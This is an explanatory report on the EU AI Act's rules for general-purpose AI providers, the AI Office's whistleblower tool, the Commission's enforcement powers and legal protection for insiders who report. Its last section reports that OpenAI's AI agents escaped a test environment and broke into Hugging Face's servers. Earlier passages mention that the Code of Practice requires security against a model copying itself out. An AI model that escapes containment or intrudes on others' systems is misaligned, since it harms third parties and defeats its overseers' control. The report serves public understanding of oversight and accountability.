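# The EU AI Office whistleblower tool and the enforcement of general-purpose AI rules

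## What the EU requires of general-purpose AI providers

The AI Act Whistleblower Tool is an online channel through which people who work with AI companies can report breaches of the EU's AI Act, anonymously if they choose. Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the companies behind general-purpose models such as GPT and Gemini. Many of the Act's rules for these companies govern work that nobody outside the company can see.

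The Commission opened the tool on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). It is for insiders, people who learn of a possible breach through their work with a provider. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among them.

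The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it regulates AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program for screening job applicants, and national authorities do much of the enforcement. Chapter V regulates the models those products are built on. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that only the Commission can enforce this chapter, and that it does so through the AI Office. The Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, so it is not a separate agency, and every reference to it in the law means the Commission.

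In July 2026 the EU widened the AI Office's remit through an amending law, the "omnibus". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, publishes the full text as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law gives the AI Office sole charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office also supervises AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. An employee of a company that makes both a model and a chatbot can therefore usually take a concern about either to the same office.

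### Which models and which companies

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different products. Nobody can list those tasks in advance, so the Commission's guidelines add a rough numerical test. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps, the usual measure of training effort) and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from a written prompt. The number of operations is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, multiplied by the number of training examples. Training a model with one billion parameters typically takes about 10^23 operations.

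The Commission concedes that computing effort is an imperfect proxy, and the test has exceptions. The rules exclude a model that took 10^24 operations to train but only transcribes speech, while a smaller model is covered if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

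A provider is the company that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market. Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers inside and outside the Union, so the Act applies to Californian developers that place models on the EU market. If one company trains a model for another, the company that releases it is the provider, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). A contractor's staff may therefore have the best evidence about a provider's compliance. A company that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing that the original needed.

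The Act classifies the most capable general-purpose models as models with systemic risk, meaning that they could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. The law presumes that a model belongs to this class once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or of reasonably foreseeing that it will. It can contest the classification with evidence such as benchmark results, but the extra duties apply while the Commission considers the objection. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel, the Act's body of independent experts.

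All of this depends on a computing total that the provider calculates itself. Under the guidelines, the total includes computing spent on generating synthetic training data, even data later thrown away, and excludes failed experiments, for example. The guidelines allow an error of 30 percent either way. Outside researchers can estimate the total for a well-known model, but they cannot check it against the company's records. In November 2026 a group of civil society organisations and researchers made a broader complaint of this kind in an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they argued that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations and that the EU needs its own capacity to verify claims about computing and test results. An engineer who knows the real total for a model near the threshold could therefore tell the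 AI Office whether the stricter rules apply.

### What every provider must do

Article 53 imposes four duties on all providers. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the wording as it stood after the omnibus. The duties differ considerably in how much of a breach outsiders could see.

The duty to keep technical documentation is the hardest to check from outside. A provider must document how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and must keep the file current. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* lists some of the required contents, including the model's architecture, number of parameters, intended tasks and release date. The provider hands over the file only when the AI Office or a national authority asks for it, so until then an outsider cannot tell whether it exists. An insider would know if the company had never written it, or had put it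 together after the request arrived.

Companies that build products on the model are entitled to their own documentation describing its capabilities and limitations. If they never receive it, they will notice and can complain through a dedicated AI Office channel. Omissions are much harder for them to notice. If the developer's tests found that the model fails badly at some task and the documentation leaves this out, the customer may only find out when the product fails.

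The copyright duty requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Rightsholders can opt out by reserving their works from text and data mining, and providers must use up-to-date technology to detect these reservations and must respect them. A newspaper can see from its server logs that a company's crawler ignored its opt-out, provided the crawler identified itself. But only people with access to the data can see what happened to the articles afterwards, or whether the same text reached the training set through another collection.

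Finally, providers must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template. Anyone can see that a summary is missing or thin, but checking whether it is false requires knowledge of the dataset.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public are exempt from both documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. They must still meet the copyright policy and training summary requirements.

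### What the most capable models add

Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties, set out in full on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. And they must keep the model and the hardware it runs on adequately secure against attack.

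The duties apply from the start of the main training run, and the risks providers must assess include those that stem from development itself. Outsiders have no public model to test during that period.

Independent researchers can test a model once it is public, and if they can easily get it to give weapons instructions, they have good reason to doubt the provider's safeguards. But they still cannot tell which tests the company ran, whether it cut them short to meet a launch date, or whether managers saw a bad result and released the model anyway. This information about the company's evaluation and risk assessment is in internal reports and messages.

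Incidents vary more in how visible they are to outsiders. The victim of a cyberattack knows that something happened but may not know that a particular model was involved. If an intruder copies a model's weights (the trained parameters, which are enough to run it), outsiders may find no trace of the theft. Weak security is also hard to see until someone exploits it. Of the eight duties in the two articles, the public training summary is the only one where outsiders can reliably spot a plain failure to comply, and only when the summary is missing.

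### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 are short, and terms like "adequate" and "state of the art" leave much open to interpretation. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, provides more detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and signing it is voluntary.

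The GPAI Code has three chapters. The Transparency chapter offers a standard form for model documentation. The Copyright chapter sets out practical steps for meeting the copyright duty, including a contact point for complaints from outsiders, as Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* notes. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and has ten commitments. Its main requirement is a written framework describing how the company will identify, evaluate and mitigate systemic risks. A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code* explains that the signatory must settle the framework before launch, notify the AI Office of it and update it at least once a year.

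Miles Kodama and Michael Chen of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, explain the commitments in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for laboratory staff. They write that signatories must assess four risks in particular: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Evaluators should have enough time to test a model before release, with at least twenty working days recommended. Independent outside evaluators should normally test each new frontier model. Security must hold at least against criminals and other non-state attackers and against threats from within, including a model copying itself out of the developer's systems.

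On serious incidents the Code replaces the Act's "without undue delay" with a count of days:

| Deadline for the report | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Critical infrastructure was seriously disrupted |
| 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights |
| 10 days | Somebody died |
| 15 days | Serious damage to people's health or fundamental rights, to the environment or to property |

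The signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover the root cause and the chain of events. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware of the model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger the duty to report. Whether a company reported on time therefore depends on who inside it knew what, and when. The Code is also less precise than the table suggests. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* points out that it leaves the criteria for reporting an incident open. A company could therefore miss a deadline by deciding, in good faith or not, that an event was not serious.

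The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. They may also face lower fines. However, signing does not create a legal presumption that a company complies, and the Commission checks whether signatories keep to what they signed.

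A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties and must show "alternative adequate means" of meeting them. The Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with the Code's and explains the differences. Such a company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, on the reasoning that the AI Office will understand less about how it complies. An employee of a signatory can compare what the company does with a framework that the AI Office already holds, while an employee of a non-signatory has to rely on the company's own explanation, which the employee may never have seen.

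In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories of its AI code. They include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, ServiceNow, WRITER and Cohere, along with the European developers Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. The other nine are Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. Accexible, which was still listed in spring 2026, is no longer listed, but the large American signatories have all stayed.

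Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must prove by other means that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules. It called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced the decision in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty and saying the Code went further than the Act, as Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). A year later Meta did sign an EU code on labelling AI-generated content, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026), but that code has no bearing on these duties. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the large Chinese developers, are also missing from the list of signatories, though the Act applies to them too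 if they place a general-purpose model on the EU market.

### When the rules apply

The duties of model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them, from demanding information to imposing fines, took effect a year later, on 2 August 2026. The gap arose because Chapter V, which contains the duties, took effect early, while the article on fines for model providers applied only from the Act's general starting date, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* page shows. In the meantime, the Commission expected companies to cooperate informally with the AI Office's technical staff. The whistleblower tool opened more than eight months before the AI Office could compel a provider to answer questions about what it learned through the tool.

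The omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, did not change these dates or Articles 53 and 55. It did postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, which is probably why people sometimes assume that the whole Act has been delayed.

*Article 111*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Even then, they need not retrain a model or make it unlearn data if doing so is technically or economically infeasible and they justify this in the documentation. Until 2 August 2027, missing documentation for a model from 2024 is not a breach that an insider could report.

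## How an insider report is handled and what it can lead to

Insiders at model providers can use the whistleblower tool, as can people who work with providers of the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page. An insider can write in any official EU language and attach documents. Through the tool's secure inbox, the insider can follow the case's progress and answer questions from the AI Office without giving a name. Officials can therefore ask what a project's code name means or which of two files is current, which they could not ask the writer of an anonymous letter.

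The Commission invites reports on a broad range of conduct. AIWI, which helps AI insiders find lawyers and gave the AI Office limited input on the tool's policies, quotes the invitation in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). The Commission asks for information about internal practices that may breach the Act and about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". An insider therefore doesn't need to know which article a company has broken or have definite proof. The AI Office refers cases that belong elsewhere to a national channel. People who work outside the EU can also use the tool, though they may not have EU protection against retaliation.

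According to AIWI, three dedicated staff members receive all the reports and need the insider's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. Pingen adds that the AI Office encrypts reports and restricts internal access to them. Having such a small team limits the number of people who could leak a name, but the team will presumably need help from technical colleagues to judge claims on subjects ranging from copyright to data centre security. AIWI thought the confidentiality policy read well but could not verify how it works in practice.

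The AI Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days, according to Pingen, or seven days, according to AIWI. Pingen writes that the office also says within fourteen working days whether it is competent to handle the case. Both sources say the office gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. This feedback is an update on what the office has done about the report. The office may still be investigating at that point, and the rules set no deadline for finishing the investigation.

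The Commission's page for the tool does not give the number of reports received. Neither does PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, a detailed comparison of the AI Office's channels. It is therefore unclear from these sources how much insiders use the tool.

### Other routes to the AI Office

Three other routes lead to the same office, and it is easy to confuse them with the whistleblower tool.

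| Route | Who can use it | Subject | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People who work with a provider | Models, and AI systems the AI Office supervises | Yes |
| Complaint tool (Article 85) | Any person or organisation | AI systems the AI Office supervises | No |
| Downstream channel (Article 89(2)) | Companies that build products on another company's model | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 | No |
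| Qualified alert (Article 90) | The Scientific Panel | Systemic risks from models | Not applicable |

An engineer who wants to report weak security around a model could easily use the European Commission's complaint tool by mistake. The Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* page excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of model providers, and requires complainants to identify themselves. The engineer would therefore give up anonymity for a complaint that the AI Office cannot take through that tool.

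The downstream channel does cover those duties. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks for a signed form, sent by email, that explains the alleged breach and why the company qualifies to complain. PPC Land points out that this leaves the complainant exposed. The Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the file, and the accused provider can obtain access to the file to defend itself. A small company may hesitate to file a complaint against the supplier its product depends on.

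### Whether a report obliges the Commission to act

The other three routes have some formal standing. Authorities must take Article 85 complaints into account in their surveillance work (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 85*). If a downstream provider's complaint led to proceedings, the Commission must let the downstream provider give its views before closing them. An alert from the Scientific Panel is an explicit reason for evaluating a model, and the panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider.

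Insider reports have no such standing. The articles that give the Commission its powers over model providers do not mention them, and neither does *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines. The AI Office has promised insiders feedback, but these rules give them no right to demand an investigation or to be heard before the Commission drops one.

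The Commission does not need a complaint to act. It can ask a provider for any information it needs to assess compliance, without first showing that it suspects a breach. An insider report can give it a reason to act on its own initiative and help it decide what to ask for.

### The Commission's powers, step by step

The first power is monitoring under *Article 89*, which lets the AI Office take the necessary actions to check whether providers comply with the Act, including whether signatories keep to the Code of Practice. The obvious first step is to compare the insider report with what the provider has already submitted, such as its safety framework or an incident report.

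If the two don't match, the Commission can send a request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, it can demand the documentation that providers must keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Lawyers can reply for the company, but the company remains fully responsible for what they write.

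According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can also evaluate the model itself if the provider's answers were insufficient to assess compliance or if the Office wants to investigate systemic risks. It must consult the AI Board first. It can run the evaluation or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the implementing regulation, it must consider any contracts those experts have had with providers over at least the previous twelve months.

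Under the same regulation, the Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, with every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also order the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require this.

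The Commission can then take corrective measures, and its *Article 93* page lists three kinds. It can require a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, the second of which makes providers outside the EU appoint a representative inside it. It can require measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict a model's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled. The first kind doesn't cover Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission would therefore seem to need an evaluation before ordering a provider to fix its security, unless it goes as far as restricting the model. If the provider offers during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can instead make that commitment binding and end the matter there.

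In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures even before it opens formal proceedings. The implementing regulation allows these measures, which include keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence points at first sight to an infringement.

The last step is a fine of up to 3 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches the Act, ignores a request for information or answers it misleadingly, refuses access to the model, or fails to carry out a required measure.

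Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. Under the implementing regulation, the provider has at least 21 days to reply, and the reply can be up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and for a continuing breach the period starts when the breach ends. Each investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting any time the case spends in court. A former employee can therefore report something that happened a few years earlier and still leave the Commission time to act.

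The AI Office has no power to inspect a company's premises when supervising it as a model provider. The omnibus lets AI Office officials enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and impose daily penalties, but only when they supervise AI systems. For models, the Commission depends on what the provider hands over and the access the provider grants for an evaluation. I think this is the main reason an insider's knowledge is valuable, since the Commission cannot ask for a document by name unless someone knows it exists.

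### Whether a provider could identify its accuser

A provider that receives a request for information has no right to see what prompted it. Under the implementing regulation, the provider can access the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It then gets every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets and other confidential information blacked out.

The provider can also name a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who normally get the whole file without redactions but must not pass any of it on to the company. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from them if the likely harm to whoever supplied it outweighs its importance for the defence.

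If the Commission places an insider's report on the case file, people paid by the provider, including its outside lawyers, could therefore read it. Leaving out the insider's name may not be enough to protect them. A report that describes a meeting of four people has at most four likely authors, and a screenshot can show an account name or the time somebody opened a document. The lawyers could not ask the company who had opened the document without breaking the terms of their access. This gives the insider some protection, but it depends on the lawyers' discretion.

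Under the regulation, people who voluntarily supply documents for open proceedings are deemed to agree that the Commission may give access to those documents. This seems to conflict with the AI Office's promise, as AIWI describes it, to ask for consent before sharing identifying information. The Commission could argue that a report sent before proceedings opened falls outside the rule, or that the insider's identity is confidential information it can redact. The regulation never mentions whistleblowers, so the question remains unsettled. Anyone who wants to object to the disclosure of confidential material may have only one week to do so, and an anonymous insider who has stopped checking the inbox could miss the deadline.

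The Commission can avoid most of these problems by treating the report as a lead and getting its evidence elsewhere. If it requests the same facts from the provider under Article 91, the provider's response goes on the file, and the preliminary findings can cite that response alone. The right of access doesn't cover the Commission's internal documents, so a staff note about what prompted the request would normally stay private.

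The request can still reveal the source. The Commission has to specify what it wants, and if it asks for one obscure file a week after a heated meeting about that file, the provider will have a good idea who talked. Officials could instead ask for a whole category of documents or put the same questions to several providers. A broader request protects the insider better, but it also makes it easier for the provider to hide the important page among thousands of others.

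### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a provider has told the AI Office in its safety framework that only 40 employees can access the weights of its newest model, and that each needs a colleague's approval every time. The model carries systemic risk, so the provider must keep it adequately secure. An engineer knows that a second copy of the weights is on a test server, where about 300 people can access it without approval.

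The engineer reports this through the tool on Monday 11 January 2027. The AI Office must confirm receipt by 18 January if the deadline is seven calendar days, or by 20 January if it is seven working days. By 29 January it should say whether it is competent to handle the report, which it clearly is here. Feedback is due around 11 April, or 11 July in an exceptional case. Meanwhile, the staff ask the engineer through the inbox which server holds the copy and how long it has been there. They compare the answers with the framework and find that it doesn't mention a second copy.

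The Commission then requests a list of every place where the provider stores the weights, with the access permissions for each, without mentioning the test server. If the provider answers truthfully, its own records show the weakness, and the Commission does not need to cite the engineer. If the provider leaves the server out, the Commission has a separate ground for a fine, because the provider gave an incomplete answer to a formal request. Without the engineer's report, the Commission would probably have accepted the incomplete answer.

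The Commission still has to prove that the answer was incomplete. Using the engineer's screenshot would be the quickest way to do so, but also the riskiest for the engineer. It could instead consult the AI Board and open an evaluation, with access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. If that access extends to the test server, the evaluators can find the copy themselves. A provider could argue that a test server does not host the model in the relevant sense, and the Commission would have to answer that it needs the access to assess security.

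The provider may now offer to delete the copy and tighten its controls. The Commission can make that commitment binding, or require mitigation if the evaluation has raised serious concern about systemic risk. Taking the model off the market would do little to fix this problem, because the weights would still be on the server.

If the Commission goes on to a fine, it sends preliminary findings based on the provider's records and the evaluation, and the provider has at least 21 days to reply. The maximum depends on the provider's size:

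- With a turnover of €20 billion, 3 percent is €600 million. That is more than €15 million, so the maximum fine is €600 million.
- With a turnover of €200 million, 3 percent is only €6 million. The €15 million ceiling applies instead, which is 7.5 percent of turnover.

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. The actual fine could be far lower, since the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what commitments the provider has made, including under the Code. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

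If the provider's incomplete answer persuades the Commission to close the proceedings, a later report from another insider could expose the omission, and the Commission could reopen the case.

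## How far insiders are protected when they report

If the provider in the example works out that the engineer told the AI Office about the test server, the tool's confidentiality no longer protects the engineer, who then depends on whistleblower law. That law changed on 2 August 2026 for reports about the AI Act.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. The Directive predates the AI Act, so Article 87 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies it to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them.

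Before August 2026, insiders who used the tool relied mainly on the AI Office to keep their names secret. Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* reports that the Commission acknowledged this gap but said the Directive might already cover some AI matters through EU law on product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security. AIWI went further, arguing that the AI Act is itself a product safety law, so the Directive covered it all along. But the Directive covers product safety only through the laws listed in its annex. Six later laws had amended the Directive by the end of 2024, and the AI Act was not one of them.

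AIWI's argument still matters to anyone who reported early. An employee who used the tool in March 2026 and lost their job in October would need to have had reasonable grounds to believe that the Directive covered their report. AIWI's reading offers such grounds, but the Commission's warning counts against them.

### What the Directive gives an insider

Member states have to turn the Directive into national law, so a dismissed employee normally sues under the law of one country. The Directive sets the minimum protection that this law must offer.

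The Directive protects current employees, former staff, contractors, suppliers' workers and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. It also protects a person who helps the insider report, and colleagues and relatives who could suffer at work because of the report. Only individuals count as helpers, according to Koivula and Koch's guide to the Directive for people considering a report under the AI Act. A support organisation therefore gets no protection of its own.

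Insiders are protected even if their information is wrong, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe it was true. They can report a breach that is very likely to happen, an attempt to hide one, or a practice that follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. Knowingly false reports carry penalties. The information must concern a breach of a law the Directive covers, but the AI Office invites a wider range of reports through the tool. An insider who reports something dangerous but legal could therefore get a reply from the AI Office but no protection against retaliation by their employer.

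Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, a bad reference and industry-wide blacklisting, and threats count too. A confidentiality agreement doesn't make a protected report unlawful if the insider reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. An engineer could therefore send the AI Office a list of people with access to a test server, but would have trouble justifying sending the whole project folder. Criminal law would still apply if the engineer committed a separate crime to get the list, such as breaking into a colleague's account.

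In court, a whistleblower has to establish only that they made a report and suffered harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted on duly justified grounds. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends a test for American legislation that is harder for whistleblowers to meet, because they must first show that the report contributed to the retaliation.

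The difference could decide a case like the one described in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. According to the article, almost nobody could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. Under the Directive, the company would have to prove its reason, but only if her objections had concerned a breach of a covered law.

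People who report anonymously and are identified later have the same rights as those who gave their names. But a dismissed engineer has to admit to writing the report to benefit from the presumption that the dismissal was retaliation. The messages in the tool's inbox could presumably prove who wrote it. An employer that never knew who wrote the report could answer that the report cannot have prompted the dismissal.

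If the engineer wins, the Directive requires full compensation, and national law must provide for interim relief while the case continues. Koivula and Koch say the remedies include reinstatement and full back pay, with additional damages in some countries. At AI companies, much of the loss may be in shares. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data in which equity makes up 44 to 57 percent of engineers' pay at Anthropic. Full compensation ought to include lost shares, but a court would have to decide what they were worth.

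The AI Office has no role in these disputes. It can investigate the test server, but it cannot give the engineer their job back. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* refers to the office's own powers, from August 2026, to protect whistleblowers, but the Directive leaves that protection to the member states.

### Where to report, and whether the AI Office counts

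Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. Member states should encourage people to use it first when the company can fix the problem and the insider sees no risk of retaliation. Insiders can still go straight to an authority without losing protection.

Going public is much riskier. An insider who does so keeps the Directive's protection in three situations:

- They reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit, normally three months.
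- They reasonably believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- They reasonably believe that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation or stand little chance of success, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence.

National press laws may protect people who speak directly to journalists on other terms.

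The Directive defines an authority as a national one, so the AI Office does not count. Article 6(4) mostly solves this problem by protecting people who report covered breaches to EU institutions, bodies, offices or agencies under the same conditions as people who report to a national authority. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so since 2 August people who report through the tool should qualify.

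Article 6(4) protects the insider, but it doesn't give the AI Office the duties of national authorities. AIWI notes that the office accepted the Directive's confidentiality standards voluntarily. It is unclear whether an insider can go public if the AI Office does nothing for three months, because the rule on going public refers to reports made through national channels. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter recommended an AI Office channel that would give insiders the same rights as national channels, including on response times and public disclosure. The AI Office has since promised similar response times, but it cannot change the conditions for public disclosure by itself.

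Koivula and Koch, writing before the tool opened, expected insiders to get the strongest protection by reporting to a national authority, which could then refer the case to Brussels. This route still has advantages for someone who fears exposure, because the Directive requires penalties for anyone who breaches its duty to keep the insider's identity confidential. But the national authority may know little about AI models, and Ireland had not designated a recipient for AI reports when Koivula and Koch wrote.

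National law is the other weak point. All member states had adopted whistleblower laws by July 2025, but the Commission had found in 2024 that several needed to improve the range of breaches they covered and their protection against retaliation. Member states had also yet to add the AI Act to these laws, and Koivula and Koch warned that some might be late. If a country's law lists the EU acts it covers and omits the AI Act, an employee would have difficulty claiming protection, because individuals generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company. The employee could argue that Article 87 applies directly because it is part of a regulation, but a court would have to decide whether that is enough.

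### Staff outside the EU

The Directive has no article on where an insider must live or work. Koivula and Koch read it as protecting people whose work relationship is governed by EU law. On their reading, an engineer in Paris with a Californian contract is protected, and so is an engineer in San Francisco with a French one, regardless of citizenship. An engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract can use the tool but gets no EU protection against retaliation.

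This is a serious limit, because many of the people who train and test the most capable models work in California. Their main safeguard is confidentiality, roughly as it was for European insiders before August. According to AIWI, the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission may protect insiders whose information shows that a company materially misled its shareholders, but that requires a separate procedure.

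California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has a special whistleblower protection for California-based employees who are responsible for assessing or managing risk, as Kodama and Chen explain. According to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, late amendments narrowed this group. These employees can report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but the list does not include foreign regulators.

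An older provision of California's Labor Code protects employees in general when they report a breach of state or federal law to a "government or law enforcement agency". Even if a court accepted the AI Office as a government agency, the EU's AI Act is neither state nor federal law. An employee would have the strongest case for protection if the reported conduct broke both EU law and state or federal law, such as a large developer ignoring its published safety framework. Reporting the conduct to the Attorney General as well would be safer, but the employer could still claim that it dismissed the employee for contacting the AI Office.

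### Models that stay inside the company

Koivula and Koch also consider it unclear whether the protection covers risks that come only from a company's internal use of a model. The uncertainty arises because the AI Act's duties fall on companies that place models on the EU market. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research and development, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

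If a company is training a model for release, its duties already apply during development, and an insider can report a breach of them. It is less clear whether the rules cover a model that the company never intends to release but uses to write its own software, because this use may be neither purely scientific research nor placing a model on the market. An insider who wrongly believes the rules apply could still rely on the reasonable grounds test. SB 53 is clearer because it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

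### The promise in the Code of Practice

Companies that signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter have also accepted Measure 8.3, which requires them to promote a "healthy risk culture". The measure mentions telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy, and not retaliating against anyone who gives competent authorities information about systemic risks if the person has reasonable grounds to believe it.

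Kodama and Chen present both as commitments. The wording in the Future of Life Institute's copy is weaker, because both appear in a list of "examples of indicators" of a healthy culture, joined by "and/or". Under this wording, a signatory accused of retaliation could argue that it promised a healthy culture overall and point to its staff surveys or its busy internal reporting channel. That would be a weak defence if the retaliation were proven.

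On paper, the measure covers some people the Directive does not. It applies to "any person" who obtained the information through work for the signatory, with no condition about EU law, so it includes staff in California. It also concerns systemic risks, whether or not the company has broken a law.

If a signatory breaks the promise, the AI Office can consider this when checking whether the company follows the Code. It could ask more questions and give less weight to the company's assurances. A fine is less likely, because the Commission would have to show that the retaliation was part of a breach of the Act itself. For example, it could show that the company failed to manage systemic risks because it silenced the people who found them.

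Measure 8.3 gives a dismissed person no right to compensation or reinstatement. To claim either, they would have to rely on the Directive, another whistleblower law or, if the company wrote its promise not to retaliate into its employment terms, their contract.

### The OpenAI dismissals

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said an investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company gave no further details and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

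The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

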